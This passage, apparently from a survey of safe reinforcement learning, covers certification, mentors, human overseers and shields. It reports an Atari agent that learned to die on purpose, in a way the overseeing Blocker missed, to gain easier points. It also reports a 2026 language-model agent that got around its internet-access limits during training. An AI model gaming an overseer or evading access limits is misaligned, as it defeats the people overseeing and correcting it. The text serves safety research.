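A robot can test larger changes if it is allowed to run new policies before they are certified. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) starts by building a collection of policies in simulation. For an arm that strikes a hockey puck, the collection contains one policy for each region of the table where the puck could stop. *SafeAPT* tests each candidate policy under several values for unknown properties such as friction, and for each region keeps the one with the best worst-case safety score.

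On the real robot, SafeAPT uses the simulated scores as a first guess and corrects them with a Gaussian process after each trial. Like SafeOpt, it tries a policy only if the lower edge of its confidence band, here μ(*x*) − κσ(*x*), is at or above the safety limit. If the predictions and uncertainties are accurate, each trial has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit when κ = 2. With a 2.3% chance per trial, fifteen independent trials would have a 29% chance of at least one violation.

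In a simulated landing task, the lander has to hover at 100 metres and must not go below 40. SafeAPT's first trial hovered at around 200 metres, and it came down as its estimates improved. It had no violations in this task, and few in the two others:

| Method | Landing | Avoiding obstacles with an arm | Simulated hockey | Physical hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
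| Without learning safety from real trials | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| With only one simulated condition | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |

These are average violations per run, with 20 trials per run in simulation and 15 on the physical robot. The second row shows how unreliable simulated safety scores can be, even when each is the worst score over several conditions. In simulated hockey, a learner that relied on these scores violated the limit in more than three-quarters of its trials.

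The physical test used a Kuka arm on a low-friction surface. The puck had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the edge, and SafeAPT reached 97% of the maximum reward without a violation. There were eight runs of 15 trials each, so the chance of a violation during a run could still be as high as 31%. Kaushik and colleagues also state that their probability bound depends on an accurate Gaussian process. The 0.33 for the simulated arm would result if five of the 15 runs had one violation each.

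SafeAPT can switch between quite different policies because it doesn't need to reweight old data, but each new policy gets its first real test only when it runs. Tangri and Calliess suggest that methods like this could generate candidates for Dejavu. SafeAPT's policies are deterministic, though, so engineers would have to add some randomness before they could compute the weights.

Another way to use real data is to let the policy adapt. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the policy receives a short list of numbers that describes how the current system behaves. The robot estimates these numbers from *N* real samples, and the paper proves that

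$$J_c\le d+L_c\,\varepsilon(N),$$

where ε(*N*) is the average error in the estimate and $L_c$ is how sharply expected cost can change with it. With a budget of 25 and an $L_c$ of 100, an error of 0.1 allows a cost of 35, and an error of 0.01 allows 26. The bound is loosest when the robot has the least data, so it permits overspending at exactly the stage where safe exploration forbids it. Engineers could compensate by training with a budget of 15, but they would need to know $L_c$ and the initial error in advance.

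### An intermediate environment

Engineers can also find some problems before any real trial by adding a stage between the training simulator and the real world. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) does this for robots that navigate indoors by camera. It trains one policy to reach the goal and a backup policy to avoid collisions. The "Lab" stage is more realistic than the first simulator, and safety matters more there. While the robot learns in this stage, the backup takes over whenever a learned estimate of danger exceeds a threshold.

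Before testing a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, Hsu and colleagues used a statistical method, PAC-Bayes, to calculate lower bounds on its average performance and safety in environments it hadn't seen. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports bounds of 70–90%. A bound of 80% on the probability of staying safe would allow a failure in one environment out of five.

Unlike Dejavu's, these bounds describe how well the policies do on average over many environments, and a policy can do much worse than average in a particular building. They also assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as those used to calculate the bounds. That is plausible for another set of realistic simulated rooms but harder to defend for real ones. Dejavu avoids this assumption by collecting its data on the system where the candidate will run, which requires a policy that can already run there safely.

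An intermediate stage can also show engineers how large a safety margin they need. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* suggests making obstacles larger during training to allow for the deeper incursions seen in the more detailed simulator. A margin of ten centimetres would cover the worst of these, but errors in reality could be larger than those in the simulator.

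### When a certificate expires

A certificate applies to the machine and its surroundings as they were when engineers collected the data. Kim and colleagues list sensor noise, contact physics, motor limits and variation in objects as differences between the simulator and the real system that can invalidate a safety claim from simulation. All of these can also change for the same robot after certification.

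Dejavu assumes fixed dynamics and independent runs that begin under the same conditions. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics to future work. If the motors wear, the 10% probability limit may no longer hold, even if every test was correct when it was run.

Their formula for the effect of simulator errors gives a sense of how much change a certificate can absorb, because it works equally well for a robot before and after wear. If the starting conditions stay the same, the expected cost changes by at most

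$$\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the average change in the probabilities of what happens next, measured by total variation distance. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1, this is 9,900ε. A policy with a cost of 4 under a budget of 5 is therefore certain to remain safe only if ε is at most about 0.0001. Most changes of that size or larger won't cause the worst case, but the old certificate can't show which ones will.

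A machine can also change while engineers are collecting data. Suppose wear raises a candidate policy's expected cost from 3 to 6 halfway through, under a budget of 5. The recordings average 4.5, so with enough of them the policy could pass the test even though it is now over budget. Discarding old recordings reduces this risk but makes a slow test even longer. Running a robot for 19 hours to certify a policy also adds wear.

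Monitoring a deployed policy takes less data than certifying a new one, because recordings of the policy itself need no reweighting. Engineers can reverse the bet, so that the capital grows when costs are above the budget. If the budget is 5, the highest possible cost is 100 and every run costs 10, a stake of 10 multiplies the capital by 1.5 per run and reaches 40 after ten runs. But the capital shrinks while the machine is safe. After 100 runs at a cost of 3, the same bet would need about 65 runs at a cost of 10 to reach 40, so engineers would have to restart the bet regularly and divide the allowed probability of a false alarm among the restarts.

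Some methods try to adapt to changes as they happen. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) recalibrates a simulator from real trajectories and retrains the policy only when the system detects an anomaly. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a safety filter estimates its model's error and hands control to a safety policy earlier when that error is large. The researchers tested the filter on a simulated robot arm with changed time steps and observations delayed by up to four steps. In one case, it rescued a run that would otherwise have failed.

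Such methods can reduce harm before a new certificate is available, but they don't provide one. A retrained policy is a new policy, and if it was trained on the latest recordings, Dejavu can't also use them to test it. Going back to an older certified policy doesn't necessarily help either, because its certificate also dates from before the wear. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that researchers report how much real data their adaptation used and how well the policy copes with changes that nobody calibrated for.

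## Hazards that cannot be discovered by trying them

Recordings of a robot's past behaviour contain no evidence about an action that the robot has never taken. The robot can usually get that evidence by trying the action, but even one try may be too risky if the action might cause an irreparable error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

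### Three kinds of unknown hazard

A hazard can be unknown in three different ways:

- The designers know the kind of harm but not where it lies. A rover's designers know that it must not tip over, but not which slopes will tip it.
- The harm is missing from the cost function. The rover drives over a fossil that nobody told it to protect, and its recorded cost is zero.
- The harm lies outside everything that the learner's model can represent. The walking robot with the power cable is an example. Its cost function records falls, but none of its simulators can produce a snagged cable.

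Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, in *Learning to be cautious*, observe that designers generally can't anticipate every situation an autonomous system may face, so all three kinds of hazard are likely to occur in practice. A hazard with an unknown location is the easiest to handle, because the cost function would record the harm and the model could predict it. But when a single error can't be undone, a learner can't find such a hazard safely without outside help or knowledge.

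### The Heaven or Hell problem

The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. The agent has two actions that it has never tried.
2. One leads to unlimited reward ("Heaven") and the other to unlimited loss ("Hell"), with no way back from either.
3. Nothing that the agent has observed or been told indicates which is which.

If the two actions swapped their consequences, the agent would notice no difference before acting, so it chooses the first action with the same probability *p* in both cases. It enters Hell with probability *p* in one case and 1 − *p* in the other. At least one of these is 50% or more, whatever algorithm or computer the agent uses.

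The problem arises even when rewards are bounded. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every later step and Hell gives 0. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that enters Hell gets 999 less reward than one that enters Heaven. The lowest expected loss any agent can guarantee is 499.5, which it achieves by tossing a coin.

Adding a third action that does nothing only partly helps. An agent that knows that waiting is harmless can be certain of avoiding Hell by waiting, but then it never reaches Heaven, so it still can't guarantee a high reward. It also needs some way of knowing that waiting is harmless.

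Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents can recover from any error. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. Some definitions of regret don't count this damage, because they compare an agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in a trap where all remaining actions are equally bad therefore counts as optimal.

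Any guarantee of high reward therefore needs an outside assumption that removes one of the premises. The main candidates are:

- Every error is recoverable, for example because someone resets the agent or because it can always get back to where it was.
- The agent has prior knowledge, such as the exact safety constraint or a safe policy.
- The agent always has a harmless fallback action, and its other choices aren't all completely unfamiliar.
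- The agent can ask someone who knows more.

Safe-set and baseline methods rely mostly on prior knowledge.

### Choosing to do nothing

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent with a harmless fallback action. In each of *T* rounds, the agent observes a situation *x*, described by *n* numbers, and either commits or abstains. If it commits, it follows a policy it learned earlier and receives a reward *r*(*x*), which is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If it abstains, it receives 0 and learns nothing about *r*(*x*).

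A delivery drone could face this choice before each flight. Let *x* be the difference between today's wind and the wind in which the drone trained. The drone commits by flying and abstains by staying on the ground. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing is worthwhile at *x* = 0 and that the reward changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. The agent's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max\{0,\,r(x_t)\}-y_t\,r(x_t)\Big),$$

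where $y_t$ is 1 if it commits and 0 if it abstains.

Their first theorem shows why the agent must be cautious. Suppose the average distance of situations from zero is infinite. This happens, for example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Then there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. The proof uses $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the expected regret from the first round alone is at least

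$$\mathbb{E}\big[0-(1-L\|x\|)\big]=L\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|-1=\infty.$$

The same reasoning applies to an agent that commits with some fixed probability, no matter how unfamiliar the situation is. Many standard algorithms start by trying every action once, so they fail here.

The infinite result requires that distances have no upper limit. If the largest distance in the example is 2²⁰ (about a million) and it is assigned all the remaining probability, the expected regret of the first commitment is only 20 when *L* = 1. Although that average may be tolerable, it includes a chance of about one in 500,000 of losing about a million.

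The second theorem shows that caution can't always succeed. Suppose every situation is at distance *T*, and committing there has a reward of either 1 or 1 − *LT*. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than *T*:

1. Let a coin toss decide which of the two rewards is real. Abstaining reveals nothing, so whether the agent ever commits can't depend on the toss.
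2. If the agent commits at some point, there is a 50% chance that it loses *LT* − 1. Its expected regret is at least (*LT* − 1)/2.
3. If the agent never commits, there is a 50% chance that it misses a reward of 1 in every round. Its expected regret is *T*/2.
4. An agent that sometimes commits and sometimes doesn't has a weighted average of these, which can't be below the smaller one. Both grow in proportion to *T*.

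The published proof has an error in its last step. It multiplies by the smaller of the two probabilities, which is zero for an agent that always abstains. Using the weighted average instead fixes the error, so the theorem still holds.

With *L* = 1 and *T* = 1,000, a wrong commitment costs 999. Ignoring noise in the rewards, three simple strategies have these regrets:

| Strategy | If committing earns 1 | If committing earns −999 |
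|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 1,000 | 0 |
| Commit once, and continue only if the reward is 1 | 0 | 999 |
| Toss a coin between these two strategies | 500 on average | 499.5 on average |

Deciding by the flip of a slightly biased coin gives the best possible guarantee, an expected regret of 499.75. But regret counts a missed delivery and a crash as the same kind of loss. If −999 represents a fatal accident, a designer should surely give up the chance of gaining 1,000. Liaw and Plaut also conclude that the agent should always abstain when every situation is this unfamiliar.

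### Learning inside a trusted region

When some situations are familiar, the agent can do better. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln *T* around *x* = 0 and divide it into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. Abstain in every situation outside these cubes.
3. Inside a cube, commit until the average reward is so low that committing must be harmful there, even after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube. Then always abstain in that cube.

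With *T* = 1,000 and one dimension, the radius is 6.9 and each cube is 0.1 wide. An agent that faces only situations at distance 1,000 therefore never commits.

Inside the ball, the agent still learns by trial and error, and it can lose up to about 7*L* from a single commitment. If *L* = 1, this is small compared with the 1,000 that the agent could earn in total. If *L* = 100, the loss can reach 700, and the radius doesn't shrink to compensate. The algorithm therefore doesn't rule out every accident that a designer would call catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed *T*. Any finite loss becomes negligible over a long enough run, but a death does not.

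If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's expected regret is at most a constant times

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,P\big(\|x\|\ge\ln T\big),$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the cost of abstaining outside the ball. In the first term, the average regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/(n+2)}$, apart from logarithms. Reducing this factor to 0.1 takes 10ⁿ⁺² rounds, which is a thousand for one dimension and a trillion for ten. For the 45 numbers that the race car's controller used in the SBSRL test, it would take 10⁴⁷. The number grows so fast because the agent tests each cube separately, and every extra dimension multiplies the number of cubes.

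### What a mentor must know

A mentor removes the third premise of the Heaven or Hell problem, because the agent can learn which action is safe without trying the other one. Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor and lets the agent delegate individual decisions to it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with an agent that plans for the worst case. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask the mentor whenever a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. They build on *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024).

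| Method | What the mentor must be able to do | How often the agent asks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap, and sometimes choose a best action | Roughly $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ times | Regret against the best policy goes to zero as γ approaches 1 |
| Cohen and Hutter | Avoid the disaster in question | With a probability that goes to zero | The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and probably never causes the disaster |
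| Plaut and colleagues | Be almost always safe | At most about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ times | Average regret against the mentor goes to zero |

Here γ is the discount factor, *T* is the number of steps, and *n* is the number of dimensions. The formulas leave out constants and other factors.

Kosoy's agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. The agent treats an action as safe only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Suppose three hypotheses remain at a junction, and the probability that the advisor turns left is 0.3 under the first, 0.1 under the second and 0 under the third. The agent won't turn left by itself, so it delegates the choice to the advisor. If the advisor turns left, this rules out the third hypothesis, and the agent can turn left safely from then on.

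The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. In a problem without traps, an advisor that chooses actions at random would qualify, because it sometimes picks the best one. The agent can therefore end up much better than its advisor.

Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that it is below

$$C\,\Big(N^6\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+A\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

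where *C* is a constant, ε is the advisor's minimum probability of taking a best action, *A* is the number of actions, and $\bar t$ measures how costly recoverable mistakes are. The bound is very loose. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9999, it is about 7.5 even if *C* is 1 and $\bar t$ is 0. Getting it down to 0.1 would require an agent that plans about 300 billion steps ahead. The theorem also needs a finite number of states and a list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

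### Expecting the worst from anything new

Cohen and Hutter allow an infinite list of possible world models, which can include every computable one. Their agent gives each model a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

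Suppose five models have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and only the last predicts that a certain action is disastrous. With β = 0.9, the agent considers only the first three models and ignores the last one's prediction. With β = 0.995, it considers all five and avoids the action.

This agent would explore very little by itself. At each step, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

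The safety theorem covers events that nobody has described to the agent. Its proof gives the true world model a twin, which makes the same predictions until some event *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, no evidence can count against the twin without counting equally against the true model. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor act. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by itself is at least

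$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where *w* is the true model's initial probability and $c_E$ is the twin's initial probability divided by *w*.

An agent alone can't solve the Heaven or Hell problem because it lacks evidence, and here that lack of evidence becomes the reason for caution. But choosing β is difficult. If *w* and $c_E$ are both 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Nobody can calculate $c_E$ for a hazard that nobody has thought of, so designers can't know whether their β is high enough. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model.

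The theorem also applies equally to harmful and useful events. A sufficiently pessimistic robot won't use a new corridor, however convenient, until the mentor has used it. And once an event has happened, even if the mentor caused it, the theorem no longer protects against a repetition, because the evidence has refuted the twin.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor instead of just copying it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

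The main obstacle is computation. Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as an ideal that is tractable only for very simple sets of models. The theorem also assumes that the true environment is in the set, and a smaller, more practical set might leave out the hazard, which would recreate the power cable problem.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid probabilities over world models and use distances between situations instead. Their agent tries to maximise the probability of getting through all *T* steps without a catastrophe, and it learns only from what the mentor does when asked. They assume what they call local generalization:

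$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in that step. So if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, the same action is nearly as safe in a similar one.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as *T* grows. In their construction, the line from 0 to 1 is divided into many short sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. The agent can't use the safe action in one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

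Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and *L* = 1. The risky action then causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. With 1,000 questions, the agent can learn about at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses in the rest, it makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows every section is never in danger.

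The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from limited examples. The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues published in 2025 then works as follows:

1. Predict what the mentor would do in the current situation.
2. Find the nearest earlier situation in which the agent asked because it was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
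3. If it is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor and copy the answer. Otherwise, take the predicted action.
4. Also ask at random steps, to keep improving the predictions.

A wrong prediction in step 3 adds at most *L*ε to the probability of catastrophe, because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation. With *L* = 1 and ε = 0.001, 20 wrong predictions add at most 2 percentage points in total.

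The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to reward in environments with traps, comparing the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's loss is the full difference in reward between them.

High dimensions are again a problem. Ignoring constants, reducing the average regret to 0.1 takes 10²ⁿ⁺² steps, which is 10,000 for one dimension and 10²² for ten. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the formula allows about 530,000 questions, so the mentor might have to help on more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they suggest that earlier recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions.

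### When a tiny change is fatal

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm and the two papers on asking for help all assume that similar situations have similar consequences. The assumption fails where a small change makes a large difference. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots on an X-ray. Normally, a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm carry similar risks of cancer. But suppose spots of up to 3 mm need no treatment and larger ones are fatal if untreated. If the mentor left a 3 mm spot untreated, an agent that counts anything within 0.2 mm as familiar may leave a 3.1 mm spot untreated without asking for help.

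Liaw and Plaut's algorithm could fail here too. Suppose one of its cubes covers spots from 2.91 to 3.01 mm. Leaving a spot alone has a reward of 1 if the spot is below the threshold and −5 if it is above. If a tenth of the spots in the cube are above the threshold, the average reward for leaving them alone is 0.4, so the agent continues to leave them all alone.

Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need this description, only a way to detect unfamiliar situations. So the assumption can be true even when there is a sharp threshold. But whoever builds the detector must know that 3 mm matters, or have data that show it, and this is what the agent was supposed to find out safely. A detector that treats every small difference as unfamiliar would make the agent ask almost every time. Plaut and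 colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection of unfamiliar situations is a major open problem.

A better defence is that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without one, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy is simple. A steep but gradual change is also less serious than a sudden jump. If the risk rises from 0 to 1 over a tenth of a millimetre, *L* is 10 per millimetre, and the agent can compensate by asking about more closely spaced cases.

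Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't measure distances. If nobody has ever left a spot above 3 mm untreated, doing so would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would ask first. But it would have similar reasons to ask about every other size that nobody has left untreated, including harmless ones.

### When the mentor doesn't see the hazard either

Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. This is a serious problem if the mentor's job is to watch the agent and intervene, as when humans block dangerous actions during training. It matters less if the mentor acts instead of supervising, because the mentor then only needs safe habits. For example, an operator who always walks the robot around the table leg because there is more room also keeps its cable from snagging, without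 having thought about the cable.

A mentor's habits are less reliable in new situations, though, which is when the agent asks for help. A surgeon who takes over from a robot halfway through an unusual operation may face a situation that no surgeon would have created. Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to avoid traps in every state, including states that only the agent would have reached. A related forum post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, allows for "corrupt" states that affect both the advisor and the reward signal, but it remains hard to get help from a mentor who understands the situation no better than the agent does.

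The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues compare the agent only with its mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches the mentor is just as dangerous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

In all these models, the mentor also has unlimited time to answer. A drone caught in an unfamiliar gust can't wait for an answer unless it has a safe way to pause. A drone on the ground can stay there, but in the air even hovering may be unsafe.

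## Hazards missing from the cost function

An agent that has only a cost function can't learn about a danger its designers never specified, whereas an agent with a mentor can. Without a mentor, the agent may do serious harm while satisfying every constraint. For example, a rover may drive over a fossil that nobody told it to protect.

More data and more pessimism don't help. If a rover crushes fossils on 1,000 drives and records a cost of zero each time, a safe-set method only becomes more certain that the route is safe. A constraint can even push the agent towards a harm that it omits. Suppose the rover has three routes and a budget of 25:

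| Route | Reward | Recorded cost | Fossils crushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep slope | 10 | 30 | none |
| Flat fossil bed | 9 | 5 | many |
| Long way round | 6 | 5 | none |

Without the constraint, the rover takes the slope and the fossils survive. With it, the rover drives over the fossil bed.

The problem now affects language-model agents that learn by using real software tools, since nobody can list every harmful thing such an agent might do with a network connection. The Press Trust of India reported in "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments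 for several weeks.

Information about a hazard missing from the cost function has to come from another source. Researchers have tried human overseers, detectors trained on accidents, pretrained models, and learners that add newly discovered states to their models.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, let a person decide what counts as harm while the agent learns. A catastrophic action is any action that the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training, so nobody has to write a formula for it. They tested the idea on three Atari games:

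1. A new agent plays a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours while a person watches every frame. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers train a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker takes over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight reduced this to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut the rate from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, still about 100 deaths per million frames.

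An earlier Blocker for Road Runner did much worse because the agent found a way to die that the Blocker did not prevent. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer killed it, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

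These experiments don't show that a person can recognise a hazard nobody has listed. The researchers chose the catastrophes beforehand, and two of them acted as overseers. They picked only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Somebody overseeing the rover would have to recognise a fossil in time to stop the wheels.

### Why a penalty isn't enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but whose actions nobody blocked after the initial period of oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best possible score, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

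To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was protecting it:

| Agent still learning? | Random choice of actions? | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.012 |
| Yes | No | 0.079 |
| No | Yes | 0.003 |
| No | No | 0 |

Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data. At the first rate in the table, an agent that had long since mastered the game would still attempt about 12 catastrophes in 1,000 episodes.

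Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016) how success causes this forgetting. Once an agent avoids a danger, examples of it become a tiny share of the training data, and nothing keeps the policy from drifting back. In their test problem Adventure Seeker, a player earns more reward higher up a hill but falls off if it climbs too far. A standard agent quickly learned to turn back in time, but with further training its policy collapsed into always climbing.

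The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability *F* that a catastrophe will follow within *k* steps. Half of its training examples are always dangerous states, even when the agent rarely meets them anymore. The algorithm subtracts λ*F* from the value the agent learns for an action. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40 and the reward per step was at most 1, so a 20% probability of falling lowered an action's value by 8.

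The warning has to come early enough to prevent the catastrophe. When the researchers used a small *k* for balancing a pole on a cart, some fear models gave a warning only five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it, so they raised *k* to 20. The method greatly reduced catastrophes in both of these simple problems. Results on Atari games were mixed: the agent lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest it earned more reward and lost about as many lives as it did without the method.

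A fear model can prevent an agent from repeating an accident, but it needs the first accident to learn from. Someone or something must also recognise the accident afterwards, which doesn't happen if the harm is missing from the record.

### The cost of human attention

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours.

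Human oversight takes longer when the agent is more careful, because the agent provides fewer examples of dangerous actions. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ, the number of observations per example, rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, "Trial without Error" estimates at least a year of watching.

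Later systems use people's time more selectively, and some work on real robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares HIL-SERL, in which an operator decides when to correct a robot, with ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a situation seems unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. It concludes that neither approach has been shown to detect every unsafe state. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget of interventions. If the budget covers 5% of steps and 20% of steps in a new workplace are dangerous, at least three-quarters of the dangerous steps will pass without a request.

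HIL-SERL needs fewer corrections as the robot improves, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it still requires human intervention throughout training, which takes a lot of labour. The paper identifies three situations in which people step in: the robot arm oscillates around one spot, moves steadily away from its target, or is about to hit an obstacle. Only the imminent collision is mainly a safety concern.

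Recent work on automating interventions has a similar emphasis. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to notice when a robot is making no progress and steer it back towards promising states. This considerably reduced human interventions on real manipulation tasks. The paper suggests that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. That may be true of robot arms in a laboratory, but detecting a lack of progress is different from detecting harms missing from the cost function. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene and which corrections to make, but a human can still take over as a safety backstop.

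### Detectors trained on accidents

A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), it either gives the agent a list of safe actions or overrides an unsafe choice. To build one, engineers need a simplified model of the environment and a formal statement of what is unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically generates the model for a grid world and calculates the lowest achievable probability of entering lava. But someone still has to specify that lava is unsafe, and the resulting shield doesn't protect against any other hazard.

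ADVICE, which Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, needs neither a model nor a cost at each step. It learns its shield from experience:

1. The agent acts without a shield for 1,000 episodes.
2. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it led directly to a failure that ended the episode, such as a collision. It labels an action safe if it reached a goal or was the first action of an episode. It doesn't use the rest.
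3. A neural network learns to represent each combination of state and action as a point, with points of the same label close together and points of different labels far apart.
4. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled points. It accepts the action if at least *K* of them are safe, where *K* starts at 4.
5. Otherwise, it tests a range of other actions and takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those that pass. If none passes, the agent's original action goes ahead.

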